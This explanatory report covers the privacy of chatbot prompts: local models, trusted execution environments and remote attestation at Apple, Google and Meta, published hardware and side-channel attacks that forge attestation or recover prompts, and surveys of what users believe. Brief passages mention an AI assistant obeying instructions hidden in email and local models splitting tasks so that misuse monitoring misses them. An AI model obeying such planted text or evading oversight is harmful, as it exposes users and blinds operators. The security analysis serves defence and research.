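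Memory also limits speed. A conventional model reads every weight for each token it writes, so a laptop that reads 100 GB a second can produce at most 25 tokens a second with the 4 GB model and about three with the 35 GB one. Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, which makes them faster but no smaller.

A model running on a laptop can explain a letter or summarise a contract, but small models make more mistakes, and a patient would find it hard to notice a wrong explanation of her diagnosis. Phone makers' choices also suggest where on-device models fall short. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026) describes handling some requests on Apple devices and sending the most demanding ones, such as complex reasoning, to servers. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) likewise gives the need for larger models as the reason for moving work off the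 phone.

With a local model, no provider receives the text, but the user's own records remain. Programs that run these models typically save conversations as ordinary files, which a backup service may copy to the cloud. The FBI found Heppner's conversations with Claude in documents and devices at his home, and a local model could have left the same evidence. Some of these programs also offer web search or larger remote models, which send text off the computer. People who set up remote access to a local model may expose it to everyone, as with the thousands of open AI systems that Mysterium VPN found. A local assistant that reads email can still follow instructions hidden in a message.

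Other software on the machine can also recover a model's answers. A model produces its answer as token numbers, and a small program looks each one up in a table to turn it into text. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) describes how a second program can work out which parts of the table the processor has just used, and so reconstruct the answer. The attack worked with default settings, including on OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that people run themselves. The attacker first has to get a program onto the machine. If that program had full access, it could read the saved conversations directly, so the attack matters most when the operating system keeps the program away from the user's files.

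### How a server proves which software it runs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a computer, meant to let people use a larger model on someone else's machine than they could run themselves. The processor encrypts the area's memory with keys that the rest of the machine never holds, so an administrator who inspects the memory sees only scrambled data.

That is not enough to protect the patient, because the operator could load a program into the TEE that copies every prompt. Her phone has to find out which program is running before it sends the letter. It does this by remote attestation, which in a typical design works as follows:

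1. When the server starts, its processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads into the TEE. Changing one character of the software would change the fingerprint.
2. The software in the TEE creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
3. The phone connects and sends a random number.
4. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint, the public key and the random number. A certificate from the manufacturer, such as Intel or AMD, vouches for its signature.
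5. The phone checks the signature and the random number, and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
6. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the letter so that only the holder of the private key can read it.

Large models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's chips produce their own attestation report and encrypt the links to the main processor and to other GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) says that the GPU still has to hold the data unencrypted in its memory while it works, and that a lack of transparency makes NVIDIA's design hard to evaluate.

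### Apple's and Google's services

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too complex for its devices. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that nobody except the user see the data, "not even Apple staff", even during processing, and that the servers keep nothing after replying. The devices send requests only to servers running software that Apple has approved, and Apple publishes that software for researchers to inspect.

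Outside companies relay the requests to hide where they come from. This makes it harder for an attacker who controls one server to steer a particular person's requests to it. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* names Fastly and Cloudflare as the relay companies and points out that they could undo this protection by colluding with Apple.

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple keeps a public ledger of these machines. For components that could leak user data, it requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers, so a forged Intel report alone should not be enough to pass an iPhone's checks. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

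With Google's Private AI Compute, released in November 2025, the phone does less of the checking and relies on Google's own systems to check Google's servers. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), who reviewed the service for Google at the security firm NCC Group, explain in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that the phone already holds a Google public key. One Google system stores the matching private key and uses it only for servers that carry an authorisation token, which another Google system issues after checking the server's attestation.

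Anderson and colleagues conclude that this design protects users well against a rogue administrator, but that their data could still be exposed if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". They consider this unavoidable, because whoever designs the chip that processes the text could build in a way to extract it. Their 100-person-day review did not cover the phone apps or the AMD hardware that isolates Google's intermediate servers.

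Google publishes fingerprints of its server software, and in 2025 it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. Outsiders can use a fingerprint to tell whether a program has changed, but not to learn what it does. Apple's approach is stronger because researchers can also examine the software.

Both services are designed to discard the text after use, so there would be no archive of conversations to preserve under an order like the one in the Times case. A government could still try to make either company change its software, though Apple would have trouble hiding the change.

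### Mistakes that attestation misses

A fingerprint covers only what the processor measures. In Meta's Private Processing, which summarises WhatsApp messages inside TEEs, the fingerprint left out several things it should have covered. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists 28 issues that the security firm found before launch, eight of them severe. For example, the server loaded some settings after the processor took the fingerprint. Someone inside Meta could have used those settings to load a program that copied messages, and users' phones would still have received a valid report.

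The reports also lacked the random number in step 3 above. An attacker who broke into one server once could have saved its report and keys, then used them indefinitely to pass off a fake server as genuine to WhatsApp users. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 issues completely and four partially, and chose not to fix eight minor ones. Trail of Bits concludes that TEEs can protect AI services if developers get hundreds of details right, which is hard for companies without Meta's budget for audits.

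The attestation procedure may have a deeper weakness. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attacks in which the user's device checks a genuine server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. This can happen because the attestation report proves which software is running but not where. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Meta's service was among those affected.

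Attestation also helps only if somebody checks it. The Phala server that an attacker took over was running without its full protections. A user's device could in principle detect such a server by checking its attestation, but people who reach a model through a router usually rely on the router to do this.

### Attacks on the hardware

TEEs are supposed to protect data even from the company that owns the machine, which has physical access to it. In 2025, researchers showed that this access matters by placing small circuit boards, called interposers, between a server's processor and its memory.

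One method exploits the fact that the processor always encrypts the same data in the same place to the same scrambled text, so an observer can gradually build a dictionary of what the scrambled text means. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) used this method on current server memory, with equipment costing under $1,000, to extract the keys that sign attestation reports. Anyone with those keys can sign a report stating that an unprotected server is protected. The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation without running the protection.

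*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a different weakness: the processor cannot verify that its encrypted memory is up to date. A board made from $159 of parts makes the memory discard new data, so the processor keeps using old data that the attacker has prepared. On Intel machines, this let the researchers read a protected program's memory and make a rogue server report a trusted server's fingerprint. An optional stricter Intel setting blocks the reading but not the forgery. The forgery is worse for a chatbot user, because her phone would accept the report and send her text to the attacker.

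Some attacks need no hardware. *Mior* (2026) and *SKYFALL* both target AMD's protection and assume an attacker who controls the software that manages the server, which is the attacker a TEE should stop.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the server's software | Steals attestation keys |
| DDRop | A brief visit to install the board, and control of the server's software | Reads protected memory and forges reports on Intel machines |
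| *Mior* | Control of the server's software | Reads and alters protected memory and forges reports on AMD machines |
| *SKYFALL* | Control of the server's software | Leaks data from protected AMD machines |

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that physical attacks like those of 2025 remain outside what Intel's protection covers. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no fix, for the same reason. Excluding physical attacks is consistent with both companies' technical documents but hard to reconcile with the promise to protect customers from the cloud provider. De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who might get physical access, including data-centre staff, anyone who handles the parts in transit, and police who can legally compel it.

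These attacks require far more effort than reading a log file. A curious employee at an ordinary provider may need only a password to read the logs, while DDRop requires specialist skill, access to the right server and control of its software. Large operators also guard their buildings, and Meta restricted which processors its service would accept. TEEs therefore protect the patient well against casual snooping and bulk collection, but less well against a determined government.

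Encrypted memory can also leak information through its access patterns. When a server splits a prompt into tokens, it looks up pieces of the text in a table. *OTRO* (2026) describes TDXRay, an attack on an Intel TEE that tracked those lookups and reconstructed users' prompts with over 90% similarity while the memory stayed encrypted. AMD's publication *TDXRay* classes such attacks as known and out of scope, and leaves software developers to prevent them. *OTRO* tests a way to hide the lookup pattern.

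### Computing on text that stays encrypted

Two branches of cryptography would remove the need to trust the hardware. One is secure multiparty computation, in which several companies each hold a meaningless fragment of the data. For example, suppose a phone has to hide the number 52, and all arithmetic keeps only the last three digits. The phone sends a random number, 817, to one company and 235 to another, because 817 + 235 = 1,052. Neither company can learn anything about 52 from its own number. To multiply 52 by 3, each company multiplies its number by 3 and keeps the last three digits, which gives 451 and 705. The phone adds these to get 1,156 and keeps the last three digits, 156, which is 3 × 52.

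Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder because the companies have to exchange messages, and a language model needs a vast number of these multiplications for every token. The user also has to trust the companies not to combine their fragments.

Homomorphic encryption requires only one company. The user encrypts the data, the company calculates with the encrypted numbers, and the user decrypts the result. The company never needs the key, so the user has to trust only the mathematics and her own device. In a simple version of the older RSA system, multiplying the encrypted forms of 4 and 5 gives the encrypted form of 20. Fully homomorphic schemes also allow addition, and a computer can build any calculation from addition and multiplication. These schemes hide each number under random noise that grows with every step, and clearing the noise takes much more work than the calculation itself.

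Neither method is close to practical for a chatbot. Anderson and colleagues write that the best homomorphic methods are "many orders of magnitude" less efficient than they need to be, and that splitting the work among companies is also infeasible. Both methods can handle small tasks such as producing a digital signature, but the reviewers estimate that a modern AI model needs millions to billions of times more computation. Even a thousandfold slowdown would turn a five-second answer into a wait of 83 minutes. The reviewers expect AI services to keep processing unencrypted text for the foreseeable future.

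### A local model in front of a remote one

A small model on the user's machine can also prepare text for a stronger remote model. The local model could process the patient's letter and send only a question about what a moderately leaking heart valve means for someone in her fifties. It could then adapt the reply to her letter, adding her dates and her doctor's name. Unlike a redaction tool, the local model can rewrite the whole request and do part of the work.

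Experiments on redaction suggest that having a local model remove personal details from a prompt can work when the remote model is strong, because a strong model often needs few of those details. If the local model replaces names with numbered placeholders, it can restore the real names in the answer. The answers may still be somewhat worse, since the judges in *LLM-Redactor* usually preferred the answer to the unredacted prompt.

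The local model is the weak point. In Krčo and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B, which fits on a laptop, left more people identifiable than GPT-4.1 did under the same instructions. Zhou and colleagues found that models are poor at deciding in advance what to leave out. A local model that can judge which details in a letter matter may also be able to explain the letter by itself.

Splitting therefore suits tasks whose difficult part is not private. A lawyer can keep the client's facts on the laptop and ask a remote model about the general rule. A company that wants help with a bug in secret source code can hold back much less, because the remote model needs the code. Unless a relay or another company's app hides the patient's identity, the provider still knows whose account sent the question and learns that she is interested in heart valves.

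Apple divides requests by difficulty and sends the most demanding ones to its servers. Those requests may also be the most private, so Apple needs the TEEs as well.

### Detecting misuse without reading prompts

Anthropic and OpenAI keep records for their strongest models partly because a criminal can spread an attack over many requests that each look harmless. A provider that cannot read the requests seems unable to detect such an attack.

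Automatic checks can still run inside the protected area. In Google's service, software in a TEE checks each answer against the company's policies before it goes back to the phone, and no employee needs to see it. A separate server limits how much each device can use the service, then gives the device an anonymous token so that the request does not include the user's identity. These measures can stop a single forbidden answer or a flood of requests.

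These services do not solve the problem of attacks divided across several requests. Software that discards each conversation cannot compare it with later ones, and anonymous tokens make it harder to tell that two requests came from the same person. The features that protect a patient's privacy also remove evidence an investigator would want. OpenAI could not have banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account over its conversations if its systems had been unable to read them. A local model that breaks a task into innocent questions adds to the difficulty, because it hides the overall task from the operator whether the user is a lawyer or a criminal.

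A trusted execution environment could keep a short history and report only the type and severity of a suspected threat, much as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing does with text that stays on the customer's systems. But the service would then have to store some data and link it to an account, which would break Apple's rule that the servers keep nothing. For individual users, who have no company systems to hold the text, somebody would also have to decide when a warning justifies opening the record.

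The objection is strongest for models that could give a criminal abilities not available elsewhere. It is much weaker for services that summarise messages or explain letters, because anyone determined to avoid monitoring can already do those things with an open model at home.

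## Surveys and interviews about users' beliefs and trust

People decide what to type into a chatbot partly based on what they think will happen to the text. A donated chat history can show that someone typed a diagnosis, but not whether they thought a stranger might read it, so researchers have to ask them. The answers are more reliable about beliefs than about behaviour, because people forget what they typed or prefer not to admit it.

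### How users pictured ChatGPT in 2023

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 ChatGPT users and one user of Microsoft's Bing chatbot for *“It's a Fair Game”, or Is It?*, and had them draw how they thought the system worked. About half of the participants had a technical background.

Eight of the 19 participants thought that ChatGPT worked like a search engine, looking up keywords on the internet or in a database and combining the results. One of them believed the database included other users' conversations. Four others described ChatGPT as a kind of magic or a black box. Six, all with technical backgrounds, understood that a trained model produces the answer word by word.

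Participants also disagreed about what the company did with their messages. Ten expected their messages to influence later answers, although two of these thought only their own chatbot would learn from them. Another eight thought their messages only helped to show which answers were good. One of the eight could not see how a zip code in her prompt could affect a future answer.

Only three people mentioned memorisation before the interviewers did. One said that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had suggested a classmate's student number after the classmate's name. Copilot may have memorised the number, but it also reads files that are open in the editor, so the number could have come from one of those. The interviewers explained memorisation to the other 16. Four were surprised and more worried, and three of those said they might share less in future.

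Most participants saw a trade-off between privacy and usefulness. Eight accepted the risk to get the benefit, including one man who called it "a fair game". Five avoided certain tasks. One wanted financial advice but would not say how much his family earned, got a generic answer and gave up. Fifteen disguised their text at least sometimes, for example by giving a false college name, or by removing names from an email and putting them back afterwards. Nine justified sharing on the grounds that their details were already on social media or in government databases.

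In August 2023, the ChatGPT setting that participants could find for opting out of training also turned off their chat history, so several left training on. OpenAI offered a form that let users opt out and keep their history, but the link was in a help article and no participant found it without help. ChatGPT has since separated the two settings, but Gemini still combines them.

The sample was small and probably left out the most worried people. One person who qualified for an interview withdrew over concerns about sharing sensitive data.

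### How many people know about training

Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 British adults in June and July 2024 for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* and analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. About 54% did not know whether providers could train models on their messages, 36% knew that they could, and 10% believed that they did not. When asked whether they could opt out, 77% were unsure and 14% knew that they could.

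Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 British people who used a chatbot at least monthly and found that only 7% had opted out of having their data used for training. Many thought that deleting a chat or opting out would remove their information from models that had already trained on it. One of the researchers worked at Google, which runs Gemini, but the results don't reflect well on the industry.

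The other 93% may not all have been happy to contribute, because people tend to keep whatever setting they are given. Defaults can also inflate the number of refusals. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) studied websites that tell AI companies not to train on their pages, and found that about three quarters of the opt-outs on its Czech and Slovak lists came from one platform's default, not from the site owners.

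The most recent figures come from DuckDuckGo, which has a stake in the findings because it sells privacy products and runs Duck.ai, a service that gives people anonymous access to other companies' models. For its *Survey*, DuckDuckGo questioned 1,944 American adults in June 2026 through an online panel, with quotas for age, sex and region but no weighting of the results.

- 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default.
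- 25% knew that courts or police can subpoena chats.
- 43% knew none of six facts about how companies store, review and disclose chats, including that employees may read them.
- 58% were uncomfortable with companies training on their chats.

Grosse and Ebert, who had no product to sell, found a figure close to the first one in another country two years earlier, so the sponsor's interests probably don't explain it. But DuckDuckGo's sample included people who never use chatbots. The subpoena question was also imprecise, since police need more than a subpoena to get the contents of a chat from OpenAI. DuckDuckGo presents the 58% as the effect of learning the facts, but it reports no comparison with people who had not been told them.

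### Low trust and rising use

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, has better samples. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and weighted the answers to match the population. When asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence" would make their personal information more or less secure, 71% said less and 3% said more. The question covers all AI, so some people may have been thinking of scams or cameras rather than chatbots.

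In the same survey, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. That share was the same in August 2024, but the share of adults using chatbots rose from 33% to 49% over those 18 months. Pew changed the wording of the usage question slightly between the surveys. Distrust evidently does not stop people from using chatbots for personal matters, since 42% of chatbot users sought medical advice from them and 20% sought emotional support.

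The University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that more than half were unwilling to trust AI (*Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). Trust in AI covers accuracy and fairness as well as privacy. When DuckDuckGo asked specifically about data, 14% of respondents mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect it, while 39% did not trust them at all.

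Privacy concerns keep some people from using chatbots. Non-users in Pew's survey most often cited lack of interest as a major reason, followed by worries about data privacy and accuracy. But in a survey of 1,500 people in the United States and Britain by F-Secure (2026), which sells security software, 51% of non-users said they would not use a chatbot even with a strong security guarantee.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) cites earlier research in which chatbot users worried less about privacy than non-users. People who worry about privacy may avoid chatbots, or users may worry less after using one for a while without apparent harm. A survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

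### What employees admit

CybSafe, which sells products for improving staff security habits, runs a yearly survey with the National Cybersecurity Alliance. In May 2025 they asked people in seven countries, "Have you ever shared sensitive work information with AI tools without your employer's knowledge?" Of 2,521 workers, 43% said yes (CybSafe, *Oh, Behave! The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2025-26*, 2025). They had shared internal documents (50%), client data (44%) and financial data (42%), among other things, according to the National Cybersecurity Alliance (2025).

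The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Oh Behave! The 2026 Cybersecurity Attitudes And Behaviors Report* (2026) put the next year's figure at 32% of people who used AI at work. The change may not reflect an improvement, because the survey had dropped Germany, Australia and Mexico and added Singapore.

These figures are the share of people who have ever shared sensitive material, whereas Harmonic's far lower figure of 4.4% is the share of workplace prompts that contained it. Someone who pasted one client's contract into a chatbot last year would answer yes to "have you ever", even if their other thousand prompts were harmless.

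Workers who share information without their employer's knowledge may not be breaking any rules, because their employer may not have set any. In the 2026 survey, 43% of respondents said their employer had not clearly explained what they could share. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Nearly Half of Canadian Workers Have No Employer Guidance* (2026) reports a similar lack of guidance among office workers in Canada, based on a survey by the International Society of Automation.

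Other surveys asked about breaking rules. Mitchell (2026), in *Australian office staff flout AI rules, study finds*, describes a survey for the software company PagerDuty of 250 office professionals, many of whom risked disciplinary action by putting customer data and confidential files into public AI tools. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), almost half of workers admitted using AI inappropriately, but inappropriate use included more than careless handling of data.

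People seem more careful at work than at home. Among Grosse and Ebert's users, 22% said they always removed sensitive details from prompts at work, compared with 13% in their free time. More than nine in ten said they never entered passwords, bank details or passport numbers at work. Grosse and Ebert warn that these answers may be too favourable, partly because people do not always recognise what is sensitive. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with depression may not think of this as sharing health data.

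### Experiments that change something

Many users say that unclear practices cause their distrust, but surveys cannot show whether this is so, because the reason someone gives for distrust may not be what caused it. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) collected complaints from Reddit about training that is on by default and settings that are hard to find. One user noticed that OpenAI had renamed a switch from "chat history and model training" to "improve the model for everyone", and that none of the guides had been updated. People who post complaints are not typical users, however.

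The obvious test would randomly give some users a plain statement of what happens to their text and others the usual policy, then measure both their trust and what they type. The available experiments have mostly varied other things. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) varied whether the chatbot presented itself as remembering the user. *Disclose with Care* (2026) randomly assigned 188 people to an interview chatbot with no editing controls, free editing or AI-assisted editing.

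*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) found that chatbots designed to draw out personal information got significantly more of it than chatbots that were not, and that people disclosed things even when they were aware of the risk. Ordinary chatbots can have a milder version of this effect. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees told Bing's chatbot that he missed his late brother, and it kept asking questions until he had shared many of his memories.

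Warnings and visible settings also seem to matter. Nezhad and colleagues showed ten students a panel that included shortcuts to two existing settings, the training opt-out and the memory switch. The students became more aware of the opt-out and used it more. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) reports that seven participants felt more cautious after using a privacy panel, and one had begun removing or faking details. The groups were small, there was no randomly chosen comparison group, and nobody measured whether the caution lasted. Still, the results fit King and colleagues' view that most people will not opt out unless a company clearly prompts them or makes it easy.

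Clearer information might not increase trust, since a person who learns that contractors may read their chats could reasonably trust the company less. Some distrust also has little to do with privacy terms. For example, 63% of Pew's respondents thought that AI was advancing too quickly.

### Which beliefs match the evidence

| What some users believe | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The company stores chats and its staff may read them | Correct. Major providers' terms allow human review |
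| Deletion may be incomplete | Often correct. Providers keep flagged chats, and a court made OpenAI keep deleted ones in 2025 |
| The company may use chats for marketing | Partly correct. OpenAI uses chats to choose advertisements but says it does not sell them |
| Opting out or deleting removes text from a trained model | Wrong |
| Another user may receive the text in an answer | Possible, but no case is publicly known at the major chatbots |
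| Leaving out a name prevents identification | Often wrong. Other details can identify the writer, and the provider knows the account |

Some users' beliefs were once correct but are now outdated. In 2023, four of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees trusted OpenAI more because they thought it did not sell data or use it for marketing, and one preferred ChatGPT to Bing's chatbot for that reason. OpenAI has since added personalised advertising to ChatGPT.

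Users who never think about memorisation overlook a real way their data can leak, though probably not the most likely source of harm. The clearest warning comes from Lee Luda, a smaller South Korean chatbot cited by Nezhad and colleagues, which was accused of leaking addresses and bank accounts from the messages used to train it.

Users pay less attention to some of the ways data can leak that have stronger evidence. They mostly worry about the company whose name is on the chatbot, while many documented exposures happened at small apps, routers and suppliers. They also overlook the risk from connected accounts. Among Grosse and Ebert's workplace users, 24% had connected a chatbot to another program, such as email or a calendar, and 12% had also given it material written by somebody else. Hidden instructions in such material are most dangerous when the chatbot is connected to other programs.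 Most of these people will never encounter an attack, but they are vulnerable to one.

*PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study of chatbots in group chats on services such as WhatsApp and Slack. Many participants underestimated what the chatbots could access, including deleted messages. Even well-informed participants usually kept using the chatbots because they were useful.

People also judge details one at a time. One interviewee was happy to name her city, which she compared to telling ChatGPT that she lived on Earth. The comparison is fair for the city alone, but it overlooks that a few such details together can identify a person.

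### Whether the trade is a reasonable one

Researchers call the gap between users' worries about privacy and their behaviour the privacy paradox. One explanation is that people weigh the benefits of disclosure against the risks and decide it is worth it, in which case there is no paradox. There is good evidence for this. Most people hold back the details a thief could most easily use, take more care at work, and turn down some offers. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of survey respondents considered chatbot data sensitive, but many had discussed health, money or legal matters with ChatGPT. Even so, $200 in value was not enough to persuade people to give an AI agent unrestricted access to their data. For a patient trying to understand a hospital letter, an immediate explanation may well be worth a small chance of exposure later.

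Malki and colleagues argue that this leaves out power and resignation. People who distrust a company, cannot understand its terms and see no effective control may stop trying to protect their privacy, and their inaction looks like indifference. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the arrangement is fair when users misunderstand how the system works and the setting that would protect them is hard to find. *Beyond PII* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that such misunderstandings limit users' ability to give informed consent.

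Both views are partly right, because users make more than one decision. A patient who wants an ordinary chatbot to explain her letter has to let the provider's computers read it, and she can judge roughly what the explanation is worth to her. But she does not have to let the provider train on it, because ChatGPT gives the same answer with training switched off. Someone who leaves training on because they have never heard of the switch has not weighed its risks against its benefits. This distinction fits the interviews, in which few people planned to share less after hearing about memorisation, but many wanted to use the opt-out once they knew it existed.

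Even well-informed users can think mainly about the risk to themselves. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees had uploaded research data containing other people's full names and personal experiences. She considered this acceptable because her purpose was not commercial, but she was uncomfortable with the idea of someone else uploading her data in the same way.
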